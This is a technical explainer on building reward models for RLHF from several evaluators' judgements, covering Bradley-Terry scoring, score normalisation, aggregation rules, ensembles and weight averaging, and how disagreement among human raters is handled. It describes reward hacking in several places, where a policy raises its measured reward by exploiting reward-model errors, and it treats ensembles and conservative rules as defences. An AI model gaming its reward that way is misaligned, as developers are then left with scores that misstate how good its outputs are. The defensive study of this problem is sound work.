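# Reward models built from the combined feedback of several evaluators, and the human labels they need

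## What a reward model is and where several evaluators come in

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response to it and returns a number, higher for a better response. Developers use reward models to train large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The LLM writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because most reward models learn to score from human judgements. RLHF matters most for qualities that a program can't check mechanically, such as whether a story holds its reader's attention. By contrast, a program can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run code against tests.

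An evaluator is anything that judges a response: a person, a trained reward model, an LLM instructed to grade, or an ordinary program. A developer can have several evaluators judge the same responses and combine their judgements into one reward. Developers do this to make the reward more accurate, and increasingly to avoid paying people for new judgements. It is hard to tell how much human work this saves, because evaluators that need no new labels were usually trained on many old ones, and similar evaluators tend to make the same mistakes.

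### From preference labels to a score

Reward models are trained on preference labels, each of which records that someone judged one of two responses to a prompt to be better. According to Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main reason for collecting labels in this form is that comparing two answers is much easier than writing a good one. The label is relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer it on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a simple choice between the two responses before training.

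To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the probability that a person prefers response A to response B to the gap between their scores r(A) and r(B):

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Training then looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable, by minimising this loss over all the labels:

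$$\text{loss} = -\log\, \text{sigmoid}\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. If the label favours A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the label favours B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a correction almost three times as strong.

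Two features of the formula matter when combining several reward models. First, it uses only the gap between two scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 fit the label exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.2, and raw scores from different models can't be compared directly. Second, it doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's wavering. If 70 people in 100 prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.85, where the sigmoid equals 0.7. One person who picks A seven times in ten produces the same gap. The scores show a narrow lead for A, but not who preferred which response.

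To build a reward model, developers usually add a small output layer to a pretrained language model so that it produces a single number. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) call this design discriminative in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Developers can instead use an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare responses, with no scoring layer. Unlike a discriminative model, a judge can give reasons for its assessment.

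### What the score is used for

The model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that responses with better-than-expected scores become more probable. The widely used algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as sampling a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean score from each score, and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, scores of 1.2, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 have a mean of 0.5 and become roughly +1.4, +0.4, −0.6 and −1.2. The algorithm then makes the first two responses more probable and the last two less probable, while a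 penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from a reference model.

Best-of-n is simpler and involves no training. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Of the four responses above, it would keep the one that scored 1.2. A developer can also train the policy on the responses kept this way, a method known as rejection sampling.

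Either way, the procedure searches for responses that score highly, and some of the responses it finds score higher than they deserve. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its measured reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. The risk grows during training because the reward model learns from a finite set of responses. As Pan and colleagues point out, the policy drifts steadily away from anything in that set, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

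### Why one evaluator is not enough

People disagree more than the usual agreement figures suggest. Human annotators agreed with each other on close to 80% of comparisons in a 300-sample check by *TaP* (2025), and on about 80% of legal comparisons in a double-blind check by *LegalRewardBench* (2026). Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found much less agreement in MultiPref, a public set of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each item. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of items, partly because a tie counts as a separate verdict. But even among the 2,885 items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, and these are presumably the easier items.

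People are also inconsistent over time. When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days, they chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The sample is tiny, and the comparisons were about something rather personal, how an assistant should use what it remembers about someone. Still, one label seems to be a weak measurement even of the rater's own opinion.

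Labels are also expensive. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label at about one dollar to more than ten, compared with less than a cent for a label from an LLM. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs around half a million dollars, and Lambert expects the buyer to throw out a fair part of the early batches. Buyers also have to keep paying for new labels, because labels work best on responses from the current family of models, and old comparisons become less useful as the policy improves.

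These prices affect the size of the datasets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,400 annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one of the largest recent human-labelled sets, and ended up with 40,476 comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million comparisons, about a thousand times as many, and trained on 26 million of them. Only LLMs and reward models could have sifted that many.

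A cheap evaluator is hard to rely on alone because single models have faults of their own. One fault is a bias toward style. The benchmark RM-Bench has easy pairs, in which the better response also looks more polished, and hard pairs, in which the worse one does. Liu and colleagues report that one prominent open reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, picked the better response in 88.9% of the easy pairs but only 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than chance. A policy trained against that model would learn to favor formatting. LLM judges can also be swayed by the order of the responses. The three that Jha tested reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of items when the two responses swapped places.

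Better data can also fix many of a single evaluator's errors, so a panel may not be the only solution. The best model that Liu and colleagues trained on their 26 million comparisons reached 86.5% on the hard pairs. However, that data also came from several evaluators, with people and LLMs working together.

### Three kinds of panel

A panel is a set of evaluators that judge the same responses. The main reason to use one is that combining judgments can improve accuracy. If three raters each pick the better response 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. If they always make mistakes on the same responses, the vote is right only 75% of the time, and the two extra raters add no accuracy. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but low in bias, and AI labels as the reverse. If that is right, averaging should improve accuracy more for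 a panel of people than for a panel of similar AI models.

A panel consists of people, trained reward models, or LLM judges, and all three kinds follow the same steps. The evaluators make their judgements, the judgements are put on one scale, and a formula called the aggregation rule combines them into one reward. The developer then either uses that reward directly or trains a new reward model on it.

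In HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people rated each comparison on the same scale, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Wang and colleagues kept the three marks that agreed most, dropped the comparison if even those were more than two points apart, and otherwise took the rounded average. For example, if five annotators answer 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the three marks kept are 2, 2 and 1. The final label is 2, a clear win for the second response, although two of the five annotators preferred the first. The dataset's agreement statistic is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) partly because of this filtering, so it isn't evidence that people agreed that well before it.

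Trained reward models are hard to put on a common scale because their raw scores have no common zero. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids the problem by treating each reward model as a voter. If four models out of five score response A above response B, the comparison gets a preference fraction of 0.8. This discards how far apart each model scored the two responses, which may or may not have been worth keeping. Such panels are usually called ensembles, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the remedies for reward models that fail on unfamiliar responses.

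An LLM panel can consist of different models, or of one model given different questions. Liu and colleagues used different models. They polled each LLM repeatedly, settled on one verdict per LLM, and then merged the verdicts so that no single model's bias would dominate. The one-model version uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A judge checks the response against each criterion separately, so each criterion acts as a very narrow evaluator. Yang and colleagues describe a method called RLCF, which extracts a checklist from the user's instruction and uses an LLM judge or a small program to check each item.

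Whether to use the panel directly depends largely on cost. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy writes, which is far too many for people to provide and expensive even with a handful of large LLMs. A reward model trained on the panel's combined labels replaces the whole panel with one cheap scorer. But when the policy starts writing responses unlike those the panel labeled, the reward model can only extrapolate, whereas an LLM judge can still apply its full abilities to the actual response.

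### Three uses of human labels

A team could train a policy without buying any labels. It could download five public reward models, rescale and average their scores, and train the policy on the average. This process appears to use no human labels.

The five models had to be trained before the team could use them. *Training labels* are the human labels used to make the evaluators, whoever collected them. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one widely used public mixture of training data, which holds close to 800,000 comparisons. About 270,000 of them rest on the judgements of paid annotators, safety experts and Reddit users. Another 340,000 come from the dataset UltraFeedback, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 did the judging. A team that uses a model trained on this mixture relies on all those judgements, including GPT-4's. If it uses five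 models, all five may have learned from the same judgements. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the leaderboard RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

Next the team may ask whether all five models should count equally. It could have people label 300 comparisons, then give more weight to a model that agrees with them on 85% than to one that agrees on 60%. Labels used to set how much each evaluator counts are *weighting labels*. A plain average needs none, but it in effect assumes that the models are equally good.

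Finally, the team needs *checking labels* to test how good the combined reward is. These are trusted human labels, or exact checks such as software tests, on comparisons that the team did not use for training or weighting. Reusing the 300 comparisons would overstate the reward's quality, because the team chose the weights to fit them. The result can also depend on who does the labelling. The three LLM judges in Jha's study agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

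Real projects mix these uses. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, human-verified labels helped to select the best version of the reward model and expose its weak spots. They also served as worked examples for the LLM judges and as training data for a separate reward model. The project kept another human-labelled set outside the loop for sanity checks. Liu and colleagues also tested the first round of their process without people. Filtering the data with the LLM panel alone raised the resulting reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. The test covered only one round and used LLM judges that have since been surpassed, so the size of the difference may not be the same today.

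## Putting scores on one scale and combining them

Suppose four reward models score three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Evaluator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −2.0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

Training needs one number per response. Response C has the highest row mean, A the highest median and B the highest minimum, so the aggregation rule alone can decide which response the policy learns to imitate. But the comparison only makes sense if the four columns share a scale, and raw reward-model scores usually don't.

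### Why raw scores don't line up

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. This constant can differ between prompts. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a median or minimum across models is therefore meaningless until the constants are fixed.

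Subtracting 5 from all three of evaluator 2's scores in the table leaves its ranking and predicted probabilities unchanged. But its score is then the lowest for every response, so it alone determines the minimum. The minimum now picks A instead of B, and the median picks B instead of A. Only the mean still picks C, because every response's mean falls by the same 1.25.

Averaging gives too much weight to overconfident models, which put their scores too far apart. A model whose gaps between scores are three times too wide counts three times as much as it should in the average.

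One remedy for the constants is to fix them during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the two scores in each pair. Written as a loss, with η a small positive number, it is:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\,\text{sigmoid}\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big) + \eta\,\big(r(\text{chosen}) + r(\text{rejected})\big)^2$$

The penalty is very large for scores of 101.2 and 100.2 and zero for scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so training settles on scores near zero. This method needs no extra labels, but a team that downloads finished models can't use it because the penalty has to be applied during training. Models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, don't need the penalty, because the labels already give each score a fixed meaning.

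Once a reward model is trained, a team can standardise its scores as GRPO does, over several dozen of the policy's responses to each prompt. This takes computing time but no human labels. The scores have to be standardised separately for each prompt, because a single shift for the whole model leaves differences between prompts in place. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) uses such a shift to give each reward model a zero mean after training. However, if all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, their scores differ mostly by noise, and dividing by the standard deviation inflates that noise to the size of a real difference.

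Calibration on held-out human labels corrects spread more directly. Suppose a model typically separates two responses by 3 points, which implies that people will agree with it 95% of the time, but they actually agree 75% of the time. A 75% chance corresponds to a gap of 1.1, so the team divides the model's scores by about 2.7. These are weighting labels, and a few hundred may be enough when they set only one number per model. Calibration rescales the gaps between scores but can't remove the arbitrary constants, so the team still has to centre the scores before taking a minimum or median. The team can also use the same labels to decide which models get more weight, as in *BaseReward* (2025), which weights reward models by their accuracy on a validation set.

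### Normalising before or after the sum

GRPO standardises scores within each group of responses anyway, so a developer with several rewards has to decide whether to add them before or after that step. The usual practice is to add first:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}, \qquad R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,i}$$

Here r with subscripts k and i is reward k for response i, and w is that reward's weight. The result, the advantage A, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability.

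Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that adding first throws information away. Take a group of two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one response passes both checks and the other passes neither, the totals are 2 and 0, and the advantages are +0.71 and −0.71. If the better response passes only one check, the totals are 1 and 0, and the advantages are exactly the same. Their method, GDPO, standardises each reward separately and then adds:

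$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

Passing both checks earns 1.41 and passing one earns 0.71, before a final step rescales the sums across the whole training batch. Some combinations of rewards still cancel out. If one reward passes the first two of three responses and the other passes only the third, equal weights give all three an advantage of zero under both GRPO and GDPO. The paper presents this case as one that GDPO separates, but the arithmetic shows that it does not. On the AIME mathematics competition, with rewards for correctness and length, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO was up to 6.3% more accurate than with GRPO, and a 4-billion-parameter model was up to 2.3% more accurate.

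GDPO also changes the effective weights of the rewards. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) proves that GDPO effectively gives reward k a weight of w/σ on each prompt, where w is the weight the developer set and σ is the spread of that reward within the group. A reward that barely varies on a prompt therefore gets a large weight there. Adding the rewards before standardising preserves the relative weights the developer put on the raw scores. This seems right if the developer chose the scales of those scores deliberately. If the rewards come from several uncalibrated reward models, the raw spreads are largely accidental, and standardising each reward before adding looks safer.

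Neither order corrects for overlap between rewards. When rewards are correlated, the sum counts the part they share once for each reward. In a task where a model learned to call software tools, Olaleye and colleagues calculated that overlap between four rewards accounted for 57% of the variance of a plain weighted sum. They tried removing the correlations before adding the rewards, a step called whitening. With three rewards, the training reward ended 3.8% higher than with GDPO, but accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower.

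Whitening can reverse the effect of a reward. If two rewards have weights a and b, where a is larger, the one with weight b ends up with a negative weight once their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics run where correctness and format were almost perfectly correlated, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. Good evaluators of the same quality should be highly correlated, so whitening is a poor fit for a panel of them.

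The right weights can also change during training. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an LLM judge on four rewards, and the judge learned to satisfy the format reward after about 50 steps. Once every response gets the same score on a reward, that reward no longer contributes to the advantage. Their method therefore raises the weights of rewards that are still short of their targets.

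### What to do with an outlying score

Suppose now that the scores in the opening table are already comparable. The common rules then give:

| Rule | A | B | C | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.90 | C |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.25 | A |
| Minimum | −2.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | B |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | −0.60 | 0.34 | 0.16 | B |
| Average share of pairwise votes | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.50 | A |
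| Sum of log-sigmoids, reference 0 | −3.07 | −2.14 | −1.85 | C |

Most of the disagreement is about evaluator 3's score of 3.0 for C and evaluator 4's score of −2.0 for A.

The mean treats every score as an equally good measurement, with errors that fall evenly on both sides of the truth:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j$$

If that is correct, the errors tend to cancel and the outlying scores are informative; otherwise, one evaluator can decide the result. Evaluator 3 alone raises C's average from 0.2, the average of the other three evaluators, to 0.9.

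The median is the middle score, or the midpoint of the two middle scores when the panel has an even number of evaluators. It discounts an outlier in either direction as if it were an error. This helps when evaluator 4 has misread the prompt, but not when response A cites a court case that doesn't exist and only evaluator 4 was trained on legal questions.

The minimum treats low and high outliers differently:

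$$R_{\min} = \min_j\, r_j$$

Taking the minimum of the evaluators' scores treats a low outlier as a warning and ignores a high one. This is meant to make reward hacking harder. A policy can raise the mean by finding a response that one evaluator overrates, but to raise the minimum it has to find one that they all overrate. The drawback is that a single harsh or faulty evaluator determines the reward. Adding another evaluator can lower the score but never raise it.

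Subtracting a multiple of the variance is a compromise that Quan tested under the name uncertainty-weighted optimisation:

$$R = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(r_j - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

The rule treats disagreement as uncertainty whether the outlying score is high or low, so C loses points because one evaluator scored it highly. The rule picks C when λ is below about 0.38 and B when λ is above that. Because variance is in squared units, a λ that suits one set of models may not suit another. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract the standard deviation instead, which is in the same units as the scores.

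They also compared the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation on ensembles of five reward models, for summarisation and dialogue. The differences were small. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, the minimum was generally worse, and the cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller models on summarisation. The five models shared an architecture and preference data and differed in their random seeds, so outliers as extreme as those in the table were probably rare. The choice of rule should matter more when the evaluators are less alike.

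Majority voting, which needs no common scale, uses only the share of evaluators that prefer one response to another:

$$\text{share}(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{\text{number of evaluators with } r_j(A) > r_j(B)}{m}$$

When evaluators vote, an outlying score counts as only one vote. Two of the four evaluators rank A first and two rank C first, so a simple vote is tied. Averaging each response's share of the vote against each of its two rivals breaks the tie in favour of A, but evaluator 4's score of −2.0 counts no more against A than a narrow loss would.

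### Rules for different qualities

The rules above suit evaluators that are all meant to measure the same thing. Often each reward measures something different, and then an outlier isn't an error, since a response can be very helpful and also dangerous.

The usual rule is a weighted sum, and rubrics normally use one. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, write it as

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

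where s is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and last criteria scores 0.7. Under GRPO the denominator has no effect, because all the responses to a prompt share it and standardising cancels it.

A rubric with three near-identical criteria about clear writing counts clarity three times. Yang and colleagues drop a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the policy in effect trains against an ensemble of shorter rubrics. If each criterion were dropped independently with probability one half, all three clarity criteria would be removed together in only one step out of eight on average, so they also developed a version that groups near-duplicates and drops them together.

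A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a very low score on another. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) notes that, in such a sum, several slightly positive rewards can hide one that is critically low, and the policy is rewarded as much for improving a quality that is already more than adequate as for repairing one that is unacceptable.

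Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a rule that limits this trade. They compare each reward with the score of a reference response that is good enough, then add the logarithms of the resulting probabilities:

$$R = \sum_k \log\,\text{sigmoid}\big(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Each sigmoid is the probability that the response beats the reference on one quality. Adding their logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on every quality, provided that the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. Adding the raw score gaps gives 4.4 for both responses,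 but multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the more balanced response ranks higher.

The transformation also flattens at high scores. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the transformed reward, although the raw score rises by 2.3 points. This helps because reward models are unlikely to make such fine distinctions reliably.

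Using a reference response also removes the arbitrary constants. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and took the 85th-percentile score as the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as reference responses. Neither choice needed new human labels. When they trained a small Google model to be both helpful and harmless, adding the transformed scores worked better than adding the raw scores at every strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, as judged by other models rather than people.

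The rule works less well for four evaluators of the same quality. In the worked example, with references of zero, it still picks C, because it converts evaluator 3's score of 3.0 into a near-certain pass and the other three scores into chances slightly better than even. The rule does limit evaluator 3's influence. If evaluator 3 had given a score of 10, C's total would have risen by only another 0.05, whereas the mean would have risen by 1.75.

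A stricter method is a gate, which gives the easy reward only when the hard reward passes a threshold. Liu and colleagues propose this in their work on GDPO because they found that training often improves an easy reward at the expense of a hard one, even when the hard one has more weight. With a gate, for example, a response gets no reward for brevity unless its answer is correct. The method depends heavily on the evaluator that scores the hard reward, because an error that puts a response below the threshold also removes the easy reward.

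### The geometric median

An LLM judge may return several scores at once, for instance one each for helpfulness, correctness and clarity. A panel can take the median of each attribute separately, but it may then miss a set of scores that looks plausible attribute by attribute and absurd as a whole. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' score lists:

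$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_z \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert z - y_j \rVert$$

Here each y is one judge's list of scores. The calculation starts from the mean. It weights each judge by one divided by the distance between its scores and the current estimate, so distant judges have less influence, then recomputes the weighted mean. It repeats these two steps until the estimate settles. With a single score per judge, the result is the ordinary median.

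The geometric median is attractive because it is guaranteed to stay within a bounded distance of the truth as long as fewer than half the judges are corrupted, however extreme the bad scores are. With unbounded scores, a single bad judge can move a mean arbitrarily far. If the program rejects scores outside a fixed range, the damage to a mean is limited too. On a scale from 0 to 4, one bad judge out of three can then move the mean by at most 1.33 points per attribute.

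Acharya and colleagues tested panels of three judges, drawn from a pool of 13 open-weight judges, on three datasets. They replaced up to half of the individual scores with one of four kinds of bad output, then measured the root mean square error against reference labels. These labels came from people in HelpSteer2 and from GPT-4 in UltraFeedback.

| Corruption | Result |
|---|---|
| Wild scores, mostly off the scale | On HelpSteer2 at a 40% rate, error of about 9.2 for the geometric median and 4,951 for the mean |
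| Each attribute set at random to the lowest or highest mark | On HelpSteer2 at a 30% rate, error of 1.18 for the geometric median and about 1.45 for the mean |
| All zeros, as after unreadable output | Little difference |
| Scores reversed | Little difference |
| None | Error up to 6.4% higher for the geometric median, typically 0.9% |

The wild-score result is less impressive than the ratio suggests. An error of 9.2 on a scale from 0 to 4 is also useless. At a 40% corruption rate, at least two of the three judges give corrupted scores on about 35% of items, and no rule can recover the true score from a corrupted majority. A simple range check would also have caught most of the wild scores.

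The random-extremes test is more informative because every score stays within the permitted range. Three judges totaling 38 billion parameters also beat a single 675-billion-parameter judge with the same corruption, 1.18 to 1.55. An ordinary median of each attribute did worse than the geometric median here but matched it on the other kinds of corruption. When Acharya and colleagues added unbiased random noise as a control, the mean did slightly better, as expected from theory.

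Real failures were much rarer than the simulated ones. Judges produced unreadable output on 0.6% of HelpSteer2 items and 3.4% of HelpSteer3 items, although the smallest judge failed on a third of the HelpSteer3 items. A program can detect and discard such output before it is recorded as a zero. The geometric median is therefore a simple safeguard against faults that get past such checks, but it doesn't help when most of the judges make the same mistake.

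### Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

Running several reward models on every response takes a lot of memory and time. A multi-head reward model reduces both by passing the response through one shared language model with several small output layers, each of which produces its own score. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models of about 2 billion parameters each took up roughly 90 gigabytes, while ten heads on one shared network took up 9.34 gigabytes and had only 20,480 trainable parameters in total.

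*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared policies trained against the lowest score from three heads on a shared network with policies trained against the lowest score from three separate models. A larger reward model, standing in for people, rated the two sets of policies about equally. The multi-head version needed one pass through the training data instead of three. The experiment was small, with 1.3-billion-parameter models and three runs per method. All three heads read the same internal representation of the response, so they all miss whatever the shared network misses.

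Another economy is to merge finished models into one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, trained several reward models from the same pretrained network and averaged their weights:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Here each φ is the full set of parameters of one reward model. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single one. Averaging works because models that start from the same pretrained weights stay close enough that parameters between theirs also work well. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. When the models' weights differ only slightly, averaging them gives almost the same scores as averaging the models' predictions.

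When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did. In their simplified model of why, if a training run learns a feature with probability p, an ensemble gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while weight averaging gives it p². Averaging therefore lowers the weight only from 0.9 to 0.81 for a feature that 90% of runs learn, but from 0.2 to 0.04 for one that 20% learn. This reduces the influence of features that few runs learn, including memorised errors.

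On a summarisation task, a policy trained against WARM beat one trained against a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was Google's PaLM-L, which had also produced the training labels, so the figure shows how well the method recovered PaLM-L's preferences, not how people would have voted. To limit cost, the ensemble in the comparison had only two members, while the merged models combined up to ten.

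Later results are mixed. *Merge and Guide* (2025) found that merging models that predict future reward closely matched an ensemble of their predictions with much less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) learns from a set of preference labels how much weight to give each part in the merge, and describes the result as an approximation inspired by ensembles. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tried merging an image reward model with its base model to restore visual skills lost in training, but saw no improvement in preference accuracy or visual understanding.

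Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training, with new preference labels and a new reward model in each. A larger reward model again took the place of human raters. Averaging the weights of the successive reward models worked about as well as averaging their scores, and neither clearly beat using the latest model alone. Training one model on the pooled labels from all four rounds worked best. These reward models were tiny, at 70 million parameters, and at 160 million the ensembles did nearly as well as pooling. Even so, a team that has the labels should probably try pooling them first. Combining finished models makes more sense when the labels are unavailable, as they often are for downloaded reward models, although averaging weights is possible only if the models share a pretrained network.

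## Combining people who want different things

The rules for handling outlying scores assume that raters who disagree are measuring the same quality and that some of them measured it badly. In that case averaging helps, because their errors partly cancel. But raters may also disagree because they want different things. If one person likes long, warm answers and another likes short, dry ones, neither is making a mistake. Adding raters then gives a better estimate of how many people hold each preference, but the formula that combines the labels determines which preference prevails.

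### Telling errors from differences in taste

If 70% of the labels on a comparison favour response A, the Bradley-Terry score is the same whether raters split into two groups with firm preferences or each waver between the responses. It is also the same if 40% prefer A and the other 60% have no preference but are forced to choose, so they pick at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many labels a team collects.

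Asking the same rater twice helps. If raters form two firm camps, two different raters disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but nobody contradicts their own earlier answer. If everyone wavers, both figures are 42%. The difference between the two figures gives the stable part of the disagreement:

$$\tau = 2\,\big(D_{\text{different raters}} - D_{\text{same rater}}\big)$$

Here τ is the variance between raters' average answers, with answers coded as +1 and −1. It is 0.84 for the firm camps and 0 for the waverers. A "no preference" button shows how many raters are indifferent.

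Measuring τ for a single comparison takes many labels. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 repeated pairs per comparison, far more than anyone normally buys. Estimating the average τ over a whole dataset takes far fewer per comparison. A few hundred comparisons, each with two labels from one rater and a third from someone else, give a rough estimate, though it will be too high if raters remember their first answer. Stable disagreement also isn't always a matter of taste, since some raters may consistently fall for confident but false answers.

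### The voting rule inside a Bradley-Terry fit

Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A team pools their labels, with every pair equally common, and fits one Bradley-Terry model:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
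| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, but only 45% do. If the team removes C, A comes first with 0.55 against B's 0.45.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens in general. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. When there is hidden context and pairs are sampled evenly, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by average win rate. This is a voting rule called the Borda count.

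The proof is short in the version by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any response's score leaves the loss unchanged, which requires that

$$\text{average over } y' \text{ of } \text{sigmoid}\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \text{average over } y' \text{ of } P(y \text{ preferred to } y')$$

The right side is the response's actual average win rate. The left side rises with the response's score, so a response with a higher win rate always gets a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited labels and that the model can give each response any score. Real reward models generalise from sparse comparisons, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

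Taking a majority vote on each comparison before fitting changes the ranking rule. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. This method needs several raters per comparison. Majorities can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no set of scores can represent all three results.

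It isn't obvious that A should win, though, because 45% of raters rank it last and nobody ranks B last. The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable, which its critics say amounts to favouring bland ones.

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well-off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 1.2. If the 20% gained only 2, the average would be −0.4. The labels could be identical in both cases, with 80% against mentioning it, so no method can reliably recover average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone.

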